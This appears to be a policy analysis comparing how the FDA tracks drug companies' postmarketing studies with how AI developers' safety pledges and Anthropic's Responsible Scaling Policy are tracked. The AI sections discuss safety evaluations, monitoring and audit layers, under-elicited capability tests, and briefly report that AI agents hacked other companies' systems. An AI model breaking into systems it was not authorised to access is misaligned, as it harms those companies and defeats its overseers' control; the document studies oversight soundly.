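Japan made its safety re-evaluations binding after 2011, but it also replaced the regulator and rewrote the standards, so it is hard to tell how much the legal change achieved by itself. American medicines allow a closer comparison because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a drug may go on sale, tracks both voluntary and compulsory studies and publishes figures for each. Companies finish the voluntary studies more often.

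Trials of a new drug are often too small or too short to reveal every side effect, so the FDA may approve the drug on the understanding that more research will follow. A postmarketing commitment is a study that the company agrees in writing to do after approval, although no law requires it. A postmarketing requirement is a study that a statute or regulation obliges the company to do.

### What the 2007 Act changed

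Until 2007 the FDA called both kinds of study "commitments" and could compel very few of them. According to FDA's *The Seventeenth Review of the Backlog of Postmarketing Requirements and Commitments*, it could require a study in only three situations:

- It had approved the drug early, on indirect evidence of benefit (accelerated approval).
- The company had postponed studies in children that the Pediatric Research Equity Act demands.
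- It had approved the drug on animal evidence because human trials would be unethical or impossible. These human studies wait for an emergency in which doctors use the drug, so they may stay open forever.

For any other study, including one of a suspected serious side effect, the FDA could only ask companies to do it. The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 let the agency order studies of known or suspected serious risks. A company that falls behind the timetable for one of these studies breaks the law unless it can show good cause.

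The Act also changed what companies promised voluntarily. Clinical studies made up 74% of commitments before the Act, according to *Postmarketing commitments for novel drugs and biologics*. The share was 15% among drugs approved between 2009 and 2012, and fewer than one commitment in ten was a new clinical trial. Most of the others dealt with product quality, such as manufacturing controls. The FDA leaves manufacturing commitments out of its published statistics, so those statistics probably cover a minority of what companies promise.

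### How the FDA tracks a study

The FDA's *Report on the Performance of Drugs and Biologics Firms*, which gives the position at 30 September 2024, describes the procedure. A study's schedule normally has three milestones: the dates by which the company will submit its final plan, complete the study and submit the final report. Each year, around the anniversary of the drug's approval, the company must report the study's progress to the FDA and explain any problems.

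The FDA labels an open study "pending" if it has not begun and its start date has not passed, "ongoing" if it is on schedule, and "delayed" if it is behind schedule. Studies that the company has ended early, or for which it has submitted a final report, have their own labels and also count as open.

Only the FDA can close a study, just as only ONR can close an issue in its database. The FDA either declares the duty fulfilled or releases the company from it, usually because the study has become impractical or would no longer provide useful information. A release leaves the original question unanswered, at least by that study. In the year to September 2024, the FDA closed 237 requirements, 81 of them (34%) by release, and replaced 19 of those 81 with revised requirements. It closed 71 commitments, 12 of them (17%) by release.

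The FDA counts delays from the original schedule even if it has since agreed to a later date. This is stricter than the American chemical rule, under which an overdue action stops counting as late once the employer reschedules it. However, if the FDA grants a company's request for an extension on a required study in children, the new date replaces the old one in the statistics.

Anyone can look up a study's status in an online database, which the FDA updates every quarter. But the FDA removes studies a year after closing them, so a doctor who looks up an older drug may find no record of how its studies ended.

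### A register that was badly out of date

When the 2007 Act passed, the FDA had 1,636 open studies, and Congress told it to review this backlog every year. The consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton did the first review, comparing the FDA's database with approval letters, company reports and internal memos. According to *Postmarketing Requirements and Commitments*, the FDA's web page on its tracking reports, the database had listed 63% of the studies it covered as pending, but only 14% were. For another 36%, the company had already submitted its final report, and for a further 14%, the FDA had declared the duty fulfilled.

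So the register made companies look much worse than they were. It also understated the share of delayed studies, which rose from 7% to 15% after the consultants checked. Thirty studies were missing from the database, and FDA staff found four more during the fourth annual review.

The errors make it hard to judge the 2007 Act by comparing the years before and after it. *FDA's Unimproved Enforcement of Postmarketing Requirements and Commitments* reports that the delayed share of all studies rose from 6.8% in 2007 to 13.5% in 2011. Companies may have become slower, but the consultants' corrections produced a jump of about the same size without any change in what companies did.

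In *Drug Safety* (2015), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the FDA still lacked reliable, accessible information on these studies. The FDA's records were incomplete, late and inaccurate, so it had published legally required reports late. The FDA attributes the delay of one backlog report to an "administrative oversight" and of two others to an internal audit of its data; all three came out in 2015.

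The health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) recommended in 2016 that the FDA adopt a standard form for companies' annual reports and build automated alerts for overdue items. HHS OIG's *FDA is issuing more postmarketing requirements but challenges with oversight persist* shows that both recommendations stayed open until March 2024. The office had already recommended better information management for these studies in 2006, according to its 2016 report.

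The FDA still depends on companies to report the progress of their studies. They owed it 750 annual reports in the 2024 fiscal year, of which 78% arrived on time, 9% arrived late and 13% did not arrive. When a report is missing, the FDA uses the most recent information it has, which may be more than a year old. FDA's *Report on the Performance of Drug and Biologics Firms* (2026), the notice announcing the September 2024 figures to the public, appeared nearly 19 months after that date.

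The yearly reviews have nevertheless cleared most of the old backlog. By the end of 2024, 17 years after Congress ordered the count, only 34 of the 1,636 studies were still open.

### How many studies companies finish

The September 2024 figures separate requirements from commitments. The number of open requirements was, by coincidence, also 1,636. "Biologics" are medicines made from living sources, such as vaccines and antibodies.

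| Measure | Requirements | Commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Open studies behind schedule | 30% (489 of 1,636) | 20% (79 of 386) |
| Conventional drugs only | 35% | 23% |
| Biologics only | 17% | 18% |
| Set in fiscal 2018 and since fulfilled | 35% (112 of 316) | 69% (69 of 100) |
| Set in fiscal 2018 and now delayed | 24% | 10% |
| Set in fiscal 2018 and since released | 20% | 13% |

The rows for fiscal 2018 are more informative than those for open studies, because studies from 2018 have had at least six years to progress. The open studies include hundreds that the FDA set only recently, and these are on schedule because nothing is due yet. For example, 87% of the requirements it set in fiscal 2024 had not reached their start date.

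Vaccines show a similar but smaller gap. In *Characteristics of Postmarketing Studies for Vaccines*, Moneer, Lee and colleagues (2021) traced 128 studies attached to the 35 vaccines that the FDA first approved between 2006 and 2020. Companies had fulfilled 54% of the voluntary commitments and 41% of the legal requirements. The researchers could not find a status for nine of the 72 commitments, compared with one of the 56 requirements.

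Other researchers have counted voluntary and required studies together, which led to a public argument in 2017. According to The Rheumatologist, Steven Woloshin and colleagues followed 614 studies dating from 2009 and 2010 for an article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. After five to six years, companies had completed 54% of the studies, 25% were delayed or ongoing, and 20% had not started.

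*FDA Disputes Article Highlighting Lackluster Oversight of Postmarketing Studies* (Mezher, 2017) reports that FDA officials objected that the "not started" group included studies that the company had ended or the FDA had released, some of which might have begun. The officials also wanted requirements counted separately, and said 88% of these were on schedule in 2015. The first objection is good, but the 88% is less reassuring because it covered all requirements, including recent ones with little yet due. By 2024, 70% of open requirements were on schedule, although the FDA warns against reading a trend into such figures because the mix of studies changes each year.

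In *Postmarket studies required by the US FDA for new drugs and biologics* (2018), Joshua Wallach and colleagues examined 437 requirements for drugs approved between 2009 and 2012. For 30% of them, they could not establish current progress from public information. The typical study description was 44 words long.

*Study: Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials, publish results* (Al-Faruque, 2026) describes the most favourable result, which comes from a July 2026 paper by Maximilian Siebert and colleagues. Companies had completed 76 of 88 safety and efficacy trials (86%) for drugs approved between 2016 and 2023. But the FDA sets about 300 requirements a year, so the 88 trials are a small part of the total and weak evidence about the rest.

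### Why requirements look worse

Companies were slower with the legally required studies in the table, but the legal requirement may not be the reason, because the FDA does not choose at random which studies to require. It orders a study when it is worried about a serious risk or has approved a drug on limited evidence, and commitments cover much of what remains. A company is also unlikely to volunteer for a study that it expects to struggle with.

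The kind of study can matter more than its legal status. Companies had fulfilled 94% of the vaccine studies that involved finishing or reporting a trial already in progress, but only 36% of those that needed a new trial, registry or long-term follow-up of patients. This 58-percentage-point gap is more than four times the gap between commitments and requirements. Not every requirement is difficult, since about half of the 437 that Wallach's team examined were animal studies, studies of how the body processes a drug, or similar work.

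Studies in children account for most of the difference in lateness between requirements and commitments. In September 2024, 252 of the 620 open paediatric requirements (41%) were behind schedule. Among all other requirements, 237 of 1,016 (23%) were behind, close to the 20% for commitments. Congress has also barred the FDA from fining companies over paediatric studies, but these figures don't show whether the missing penalty causes the delays.

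McGonigle and Bourgeois (2025), in *Delays in Pediatric Studies Required Under the US Pediatric Research Equity Act*, followed 137 required studies for drugs approved between 2015 and 2019 and found that 47% had fallen behind at some point. The figure was 33% for drugs acting on the nervous system and 84% for digestive and metabolic drugs. All these companies faced the same law and the same lack of fines, so something else must explain the variation, perhaps how hard it is to find enough children with the right illness.

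The figures show that companies often keep voluntary promises when a regulator writes down the dates, asks about progress every year and publishes the answer. Drug companies also have a reason to keep them because they will need the same regulator's approval for their next product. It doesn't follow that the FDA could downgrade its requirements to commitments without losing anything, because nobody knows how many of the harder studies companies would do if they were free to refuse.

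### Penalties the FDA seldom uses

The 2007 Act allows the FDA to punish delay by treating the drug as misbranded, which makes selling it illegal, or by fining the company. The statute originally set the maximum fine at $250,000 per violation and $1 million for all violations in one proceeding, rising to $10 million if the company continued the violation after a written warning. A large clinical trial can cost more than that, so the fine alone may not make it cheaper to comply.

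A fine was also very unlikely. By September 2017, ten years after the Act, the FDA had not fined anyone for missing a postmarketing requirement. Mezher searched warning letters since 2012 and found one about missing such a requirement, sent to Merck over a study of its diabetes drugs Januvia and Janumet. The FDA said it gives companies a chance to correct a problem voluntarily before it takes enforcement action.

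For studies in children, the agency's main tool is a noncompliance letter, which it can send only after the company has missed the final deadline. McGonigle and Bourgeois found letters for nine of the 65 delayed studies. Companies later completed two of the nine, while the other seven were still late a median of 4.1 years after the letter. A bill introduced in 2023 would have allowed fines for paediatric studies, but Congress did not pass it.

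The FDA's strongest sanction is to take a drug off the market, but this would also harm patients who depend on it. The sanction is therefore hard to use over a late report when nobody has shown that the drug is unsafe. With a hold point, the regulator can refuse permission before anyone depends on the product.

### Selling a drug before its benefit is confirmed

This problem is most acute with accelerated approval, which lets the FDA approve a drug for a serious illness with few treatments because the drug improves something that probably predicts a benefit. For example, a cancer drug might go on sale because it shrinks tumours, before anyone knows whether patients live longer. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to find out.

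Trials required under accelerated approval are late less often than other required studies. In September 2024, 19 of the 113 open requirements (17%) were behind schedule. Companies have more to lose with these trials, because they can lose the approval if a trial fails or is abandoned, but another possible reason is that many of the drugs treat cancer, which has well-established trial networks.

Companies have a mixed record of completing follow-up studies of cancer drugs. MDedge, a medical news service, reported on 34 trials that the FDA had required for cancer drugs given accelerated approval between 2011 and 2016. Companies had completed 15 and ended two early, while 14 were in progress and three had not begun. *Approval of Cancer Drugs With Uncertain Therapeutic Value* examined 17 FDA approvals, some accelerated, that came with further clinical studies. By December 2018, companies had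 met every duty on time for five of these approvals and had finished late for eight. The median delay was zero months, but that figure counts five duties from which companies were released as met on time.

Some trials remain unfinished years after a drug is approved. The FDA gave accelerated approval to Folotyn, a lymphoma drug, in 2009 and asked for two studies. By July 2017, one had missed several deadlines and the other was still running, according to Drug Topics' *Post-Approval Studies Aren’t Being Conducted*. The FDA had required two more studies, and both were also delayed.

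Approval makes the trial harder to run, because once a doctor can prescribe the drug, a patient has little reason to join a study that may give them a placebo. The FDA lists difficulty recruiting patients for trials of drugs already on the market among the common causes of delay. A slow trial also lets the company sell the drug for more years before a bad result can end sales.

Even a clear trial result may not lead to a quick decision about a drug. The FDA approved Makena, a hormone injection intended to prevent premature birth, in February 2011, after a trial in which fewer of the treated women gave birth before 37 weeks. The confirmatory trial, with about 1,700 women, ended in 2018. It found that 11.0% of women given the drug gave birth before 35 weeks, compared with 11.5% of those given a placebo, and that babies in the drug group were no healthier.

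In October 2020, the FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawing Makena's approval. Covis, the manufacturer, objected that most of the women in the second trial lived outside the United States and had a lower risk of premature birth, so the drug might still help Americans at high risk. This was a reasonable question, but Covis had no trial that answered it. The FDA held a public hearing in October 2022 and withdrew the approval in April 2023. Makena had been on sale for 12 years, including more than four after the second trial ended.

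### Starting the trial before approval

In December 2022 Congress passed the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act, which lets the FDA require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval. The Act also shortened the procedure for withdrawing a drug, and companies must now report on confirmatory trials about every 180 days, twice as often as before. In draft guidance of January 2025, the FDA said it would generally expect the company to have begun enrolling patients, set a realistic completion date, and made enough progress to suggest it would meet that date.

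The change gives companies a financial reason to start trials promptly. Suppose a company expects a new drug to earn $10 million a month, and takes six months longer than necessary to recruit its first patients. If the trial begins after approval, the delay may bring in an extra $60 million by giving the company six more months of sales before the results arrive. If the trial has to begin before approval, the same delay costs the company $60 million in sales. As with other hold points, the FDA does not have to detect or prove the delay.

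Regeneron met this obstacle in March 2024, when the FDA declined to approve its lymphoma drug odronextamab. According to the company, the FDA's only objection was to the state of enrolment in the confirmatory trials. Patients who had run out of other treatments therefore had to wait for a drug that might have helped them. The FDA may require confirmatory trials to start early but does not have to, so it can make an exception for a very rare disease where recruitment would take years.

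The condition is weaker than the list that Vogtle's builders had to finish before loading fuel, because the trial only has to be in progress. Makena would probably have met the condition, since its confirmatory trial began enrolling women in 2009, more than a year before approval. That trial still took until 2018 to finish.

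## AI developers' pledges to governments: Washington 2023, Seoul 2024, Washington 2026

Developers of advanced AI have made three prominent sets of promises to governments since 2023, and no government has kept a register of them like the one the FDA keeps for drug studies.

| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 | White House, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 16 companies, in three rounds | 16 organisations at first, more later | Six companies |
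| Main promise on evaluation | Test models for dangerous capabilities | Assess models against thresholds for intolerable risk | Monitor models and hire an outside auditor to check the monitoring |
| Deadline | None | A published framework by the next AI summit | None at signing, first dates in December 2026 |
| Who tracks delivery | Nobody | Nobody named | Nobody named, though officials have met the companies |

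### The eight promises of 2023

Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight commitments to the Biden White House in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The first commitment was to "red-team" models, which means deliberately attacking or misusing them to find their weaknesses. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that both employees and outsiders were to test the models for biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear threats, hacking, and harm to society.

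The companies also promised to publish reports on their models' capabilities and safety, and to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

These promises were to last until regulations covered the same issues. The White House created no way to monitor them. In July the commitments applied only to models more powerful overall than anything already released, so they did not commit a company to testing a model that only matched the market leader's. In September the White House reworded this to cover any model more powerful than the company's own best.

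### What the 2023 scores measure

Wang and her co-authors turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no items to check what companies had done. They searched each company's own publications up to 31 December 2024 for evidence on each item. Two researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company and item, and agreed on 76% of them. Vague wording in the commitments, such as "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", caused much of the disagreement.

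The average score was about 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, and Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored lowest at 13%. Companies did worst on securing model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

A zero may mean that a company did nothing to meet a commitment, or that it did not disclose what it did. The companies had never promised to publish evidence, except under the commitment on public reporting, and a detailed account of how a company guards its weights could help someone steal them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that at least one company had disclosed enough to pass each item on weight security. Some zeros may also belong to companies with few weights to protect, since not all signatories mainly develop models.

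High scores also need careful interpretation. Watermarking, which helps people recognise AI-generated images and audio, averaged 92%, largely because companies that made neither passed automatically. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, but such reports also help to advertise the models. Red-teaming was the promise closest to a required safety evaluation, and only OpenAI and Anthropic had published evidence of doing it across all the promised areas of risk.

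The scores cannot show whether the pledge changed anyone's behaviour. The six highest scorers all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, and might have done the same tests without the pledge. Partly to address this question, Wang and her co-authors suggest that signatories of future pledges publish a report after six months on what they did for each commitment.

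### Seoul: a deadline and a promise to stop

The Seoul commitments were more demanding on paper. Britain and South Korea announced them on 21 May 2024, at the second in a series of international AI summits. The signatories included most of the leading American developers, Zhipu.ai from China and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates.

Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks by the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. The full text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), requires each framework to set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable unless reduced. Developers also promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep its risks below the thresholds.

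That promise resembles a hold point, except that the developer sets the threshold, runs the tests and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The developer may also change its approach if it publishes its reasons. Signatories must explain how, "if at all", outsiders such as governments take part in assessing risks.

The UK government kept a list of signatories and had added more organisations to it by February 2025, but the commitments made no one responsible for recording which signatories had kept them. In 2025, researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management, counted twelve companies that had published frameworks. At least 16 organisations had signed, so at least four had missed the deadline, for which the text sets no penalty.

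At the first AI summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023, four major developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. In April 2024 Politico reported that three of them had yet to give Britain's AI Safety Institute this access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). When Computer Weekly asked the responsible department whether voluntary commitments were enough, the department replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves" and were a historic first.

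### What the frameworks commit companies to do

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), SaferAI's researchers scored the 12 frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores run from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

The marking was strict, and the benchmark came from earlier work by some of the same people. The researchers accept that low scores may be natural in a field this young. However, a company that matched the best of the 12 frameworks on each criterion would score 51%, so most companies could improve a great deal by copying their rivals. The room for improvement is largest in governance (who decides and who checks), where such a company would score 75%, against a median of 20%. In risk analysis it would score only 28%,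 perhaps because nobody has yet developed good methods.

Many of the promises would be hard to break because most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps, including pausing development. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Several measure their risks relative to their competitors', so one company's lower standards could justify another's. Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their frameworks without a clear justification, even though the Seoul signatories had promised to explain such changes.

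The study measures what companies wrote, not whether they complied. A company may test its models more or less thoroughly than its framework describes. Anthropic, which scored highest, has reported lapses in following its own rules. A company could also raise its score by adding paragraphs that nobody acts on, which is how British military safety cases became "paper safety".

### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the meaning of "release"

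Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro shows how hard it can be to tell whether a company has broken one of these pledges. Google had signed the 2023 commitments, which included a promise to publish safety evaluations, and the Seoul commitments, which included a promise to be publicly transparent about how it assessed risks. Neither set a deadline for publishing this information after a release.

Google released the model to the public on 25 March 2025, labelled "experimental". It did not publish a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's limits and safety tests. In early April Tulsee Doshi, who led the Gemini product team, told the news site TechCrunch that the experimental release was a way to gather feedback. She said Google had already tested the model for safety and would publish the card when it made the model generally available.

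Google published a six-page card on 16 April, 22 days after the release. Critics complained that it contained little about tests for dangerous capabilities, and Google later published a fuller version. Google made the model generally available on 17 June. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google told TIME magazine that it was honouring its public commitments and that outside testers, including Britain's AI Security Institute (the renamed AI Safety Institute), had checked the model.

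The card was about three weeks late if the duty began when the public could first use the model, but two months early if it began at general availability. The critics' reading fits the purpose of the promise better, because a dangerous capability can do harm as soon as people have access to it, whatever the developer calls the release. But Google's reading is also consistent with the text, and no regulator or other body had the authority to settle the question.

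The dispute was mainly about publication. Google may well have finished its tests before 25 March, as it said, but for three weeks outsiders had only its word for this. A pledge requiring a model card on the first day of public access would have prevented most of the dispute.

### The White House accord of 2026

President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic had recently disclosed that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems. Microsoft had signed both earlier pledges. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting but did not sign the accord, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

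The one-page accord describes four layers of control, which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes at length. A company monitors its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and use, and an internal team checks that the monitoring works. An independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses it. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

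The outside auditor and the board committee address a real weakness, since seven of the 12 frameworks SaferAI studied scored zero on internal audit. But the four layers include no thresholds and no promise like Seoul's to hold back a model that is too dangerous.

The accord also leaves out most of what would make an audit credible. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the accord sets no qualifications or standards of independence for auditors, does not require companies to publish the results, and does not say what the board committee must do about a serious problem. The company chooses and pays the auditor. Using a separate company does not guarantee a careful review, as QinetiQ showed when it approved the Nimrod safety case without reading the reports.

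Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it carries no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge of compliance. In October he created a Super Intelligence Force of senior officials to coordinate federal policy and report within 120 days on the risks and opportunities of AI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) does not list checking compliance with the accord among the force's tasks.

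The first deadlines came on 3 December 2026, when members of the administration's AI task force met the six companies. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports the dates that the White House announced:

- **31 December 2026:** each company is to have formed its internal team, hired an external auditor and announced a process for putting its controls in place.
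- **31 January 2027:** minimum internal standards for the controls are to be in place, and the companies "will aim" to have had a board committee meet to review compliance.

These dates make the accord easier to check than the 2023 commitments. But they mostly concern setting up the system, and a company can meet the auditor deadline by signing a contract with a firm that has not yet examined anything.

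### The case for pledges

One argument for voluntary pledges is that they can take effect faster than legislation. The companies undertook the 2023 commitments immediately, and the Seoul signatories had about nine months to write their frameworks. In October 2026, Congress was still considering the FRONTIER Act, a bill on similar subjects.

Pledges also leave room to experiment. Wang and her co-authors, although critical of the 2023 commitments, accept that companies can try different ways of meeting a pledge and aim for something better than the lowest legal risk. Companies can also use one approach in countries with different legal systems. A law that prescribed particular tests might soon be out of date. National Law Review suggests that a duty to have effective controls and independent testing would last longer than detailed technical rules. British nuclear regulation similarly requires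 "adequate arrangements", but the regulator can reject any it finds inadequate.

The Seoul commitments also helped give companies and governments a common vocabulary. Developers' frameworks have different names but typically cover the same subjects, such as thresholds, safeguards and who makes decisions. This is partly why SaferAI could mark all 12 against one set of criteria. Such comparisons can weaken a company's claim that a safeguard is impractical by showing that a rival has already promised it.

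The strongest evidence for pledges is that legislators have built on them. European and Californian rules now refer to the frameworks, and the 2026 accord itself states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Pledges can also be a reason not to legislate. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that when the White House presented the accord, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. The laws that followed the Seoul pledge show that a pledge need not block regulation, though we cannot know whether those laws would have come sooner without the pledge.

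Industry pledges carry a legal risk because the companies that sign them are competitors. Under the accord, the six companies are to meet regularly to set standards, which Crowell & Moring warns may raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued developers over alleged coordination to "pace" AI development.

Recording progress on a pledge would not remove any of its advantages. The FDA tracks hundreds of voluntary drug studies, and a similar register for the 2026 accord would need only 24 entries, one for each of the four layers at each of the six companies.

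## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy: a developer that tracks its own rules

Governments keep no register of AI developers' promises, but Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes part of such a record itself. In October 2024 it disclosed four lapses in following its Responsible Scaling Policy, and a more flexible version of the policy took effect the same day. SaferAI later scored the policy highest of the 12 frameworks it assessed.

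Anthropic (2026) lists the versions of the policy on a public web page, beginning with the first, from September 2023. The ninth, version 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026.

### Thresholds, intervals and the people in charge

The policy sets capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which Anthropic thinks a model needs stronger safeguards. One threshold is the ability to significantly help someone with a basic science degree make a chemical or biological weapon. Earlier versions of the policy matched the thresholds to lists of protections called AI Safety Levels, or ASLs.

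Anthropic has to test often enough to notice a model approaching a threshold. At first it had to test every three months. Version 2.0 called for a full assessment once a model's effective compute had grown fourfold or six months of post-training improvements had accumulated. Effective compute includes better methods as well as more computing power, so using three times the power three times as efficiently is a ninefold increase. Since February 2026 Anthropic has instead promised a Risk Report on its models every three to six months.

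Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a staff member called the Responsible Scaling Officer runs the system. The officer proposes changes to the policy, interprets it, approves decisions to develop or release models, and handles reports that the company has broken it. One person could therefore interpret a rule, approve a release on that interpretation, and then receive an employee's complaint about it. To reduce this risk, employees can also report to at least one executive who does not work under the officer, and complaints about the officer can go to a board member.

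The board gets quarterly updates on these reports, including any that Anthropic could not substantiate. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors, gets regular briefings on risk. About once a year, Anthropic must also commission an outside review of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The reviewers do not have to judge whether its decisions were safe. Auditors of British military safety cases worked under a similar limit.

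Anthropic published its procedure for reporting breaches of its scaling policy in December 2025. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), a response from a whistleblowers' group, calls the procedure partial. A revision made public in March 2026 added more ways to report and let employees ask informally whether something might be a breach. If Anthropic confirms a breach that creates a material safety risk, it must tell the board promptly and "may" tell the public.

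### The lapses of 2024

When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, it found that it had finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month interval ended. It had also replaced the policy's placeholder tasks for testing a model's autonomy without updating the policy. Some of its tests left out basic methods of drawing out a model's full ability, such as asking it to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. In one area, it had not designed the tests to show that a model would stay below the threshold even after a further sixfold scale-up, as required.

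Anthropic judged that all four lapses posed minimal risk. It thought the three extra days had produced better evaluations and that the new autonomy tasks were stronger than the old ones. It thought it unlikely that it had badly underestimated its models, and it began tracking the missing methods. It could not yet predict the safety margin with confidence, so it replaced the fixed figure with rough estimates. It also extended the testing interval from three months to six.

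Three days probably made little difference. The missing test methods are more worrying, because they can make a dangerous model look safe. If a model completes a harmful task on one attempt in ten, a test that allows a single attempt will usually record a failure, but a user who tries 20 times has about an 88% chance of at least one success.

The five questions from the opening section have these answers for the late evaluations:

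1. Anthropic wrote the duty, and later found its own definition of the interval ambiguous.
2. Anthropic kept the list of what was due. One lesson it drew was that it needed to track its compliance better.
3. Anthropic could change the duty. Under version 3.4, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. The Trust has no veto.
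4. Anthropic checked itself. Outsiders would probably never have learned of a three-day delay.
5. On the day after the deadline, the teams carried on testing. The company later disclosed the delay and doubled the interval.

Larkfield, the invented company in the opening section, could have dealt with its missed deadline by rewriting its promise. Anthropic did much the same when it lengthened the interval between tests, though it made the change public. The longer interval may well have been an improvement. Anthropic said that testing every three months had forced its teams to put frequency ahead of thoroughness and better methods. But testing less often also saves a developer money and time, and nobody outside the company had to agree that the trade-off was worthwhile.

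### Changing a standard in the month it applied

A change that Anthropic made in May 2025 is harder to judge. Its ASL-3 security standard covers the theft of model weights. The standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", people inside the company working for a capable foreign government. Version 2.2 of the policy, effective 14 May, excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections the same month, according to AiNews' *Anthropic revises AI safety policy with risk reports*.

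Anthropic argued that few employees would be capable of stealing a model, and that the weapons risk came mainly from large numbers of users getting around its safeguards. This is plausible, but a company that could not meet a standard would publish the same amendment as one that had found the standard mistaken, with much the same explanation. An outsider can tell the two apart only by knowing whether the company could have met the old standard, and Anthropic holds most of that evidence.

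EDF also rewrote its own limit at Hunterston, but the reactor stayed off while the regulator's specialists checked the new analysis.

### What became of the promise to pause

Under version 2.0, Anthropic could not train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards. By early 2026 it was struggling to tell when its models had reached the thresholds that required stronger safeguards. On 10 February it announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating AI research, but acknowledged that it was "becoming increasingly difficult" to rule this out with confidence. It had already promised a sabotage risk report for every new model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. It published the report on Opus 4.6 on the day of the announcement.

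Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the whole policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) gives the main reason, which is that one company cannot control the overall risk from AI. If a careful developer stopped while others carried on, it could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models, and the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic accepted that this had not happened yet, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

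The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic's promises to delay now depend on its competitors and apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automating AI research.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
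| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | Delay until it at least matches their protection |
| A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| A close race with at least one careless competitor | No promise to delay |

The last row follows from the other three and describes the situation in which a promise to pause would hurt the company most. Anthropic also decides whether the evidence is clear or strong, and expects that it often won't have enough information to know which situation it is in.

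Anthropic might also have broken an unconditional promise in such a race. A company that expects to break its promise under pressure is more honest if it says so beforehand, and others can then plan for it. But employees and board members could point to the plain text of the old promise in an argument, whereas under the new one they must first win an argument about competitors.

In version 3.1, Anthropic added that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that is appropriate. It has used that freedom to delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks so that it could improve its safeguards. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay on 30 November 2026, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. The company will also not use any model that advances the frontier for research on future models until 14 days after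 training it.

### Risk reports, roadmaps and outside review

Version 3.0 introduced Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap. In a Risk Report, Anthropic describes what its models can do and how it limits the danger, and explains whether it thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. It must also list important departures from the safeguards described in its previous report. The roadmap lists goals for better safeguards, many with target dates.

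The roadmap works rather like the registers in other industries. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) preserves the original wording and target date of each goal that the company has completed or meaningfully modified. One goal, due by 1 January 2027, was for Anthropic to find ways around its own safeguards against chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the outsiders it rewards for finding them. Anthropic recorded it as complete on 6 October 2026, after comparing its automated system's results with those from several months of outside testing. The archive makes it hard to weaken a goal without anyone noticing. But Anthropic calls the goals "not hard commitments", and it decides when it has met them.

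The policy requires outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that readers could not judge its conclusions. Since version 3.2, the Trust can also demand a review and must approve the reviewers. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and should not depend entirely on it and similar companies for their income.

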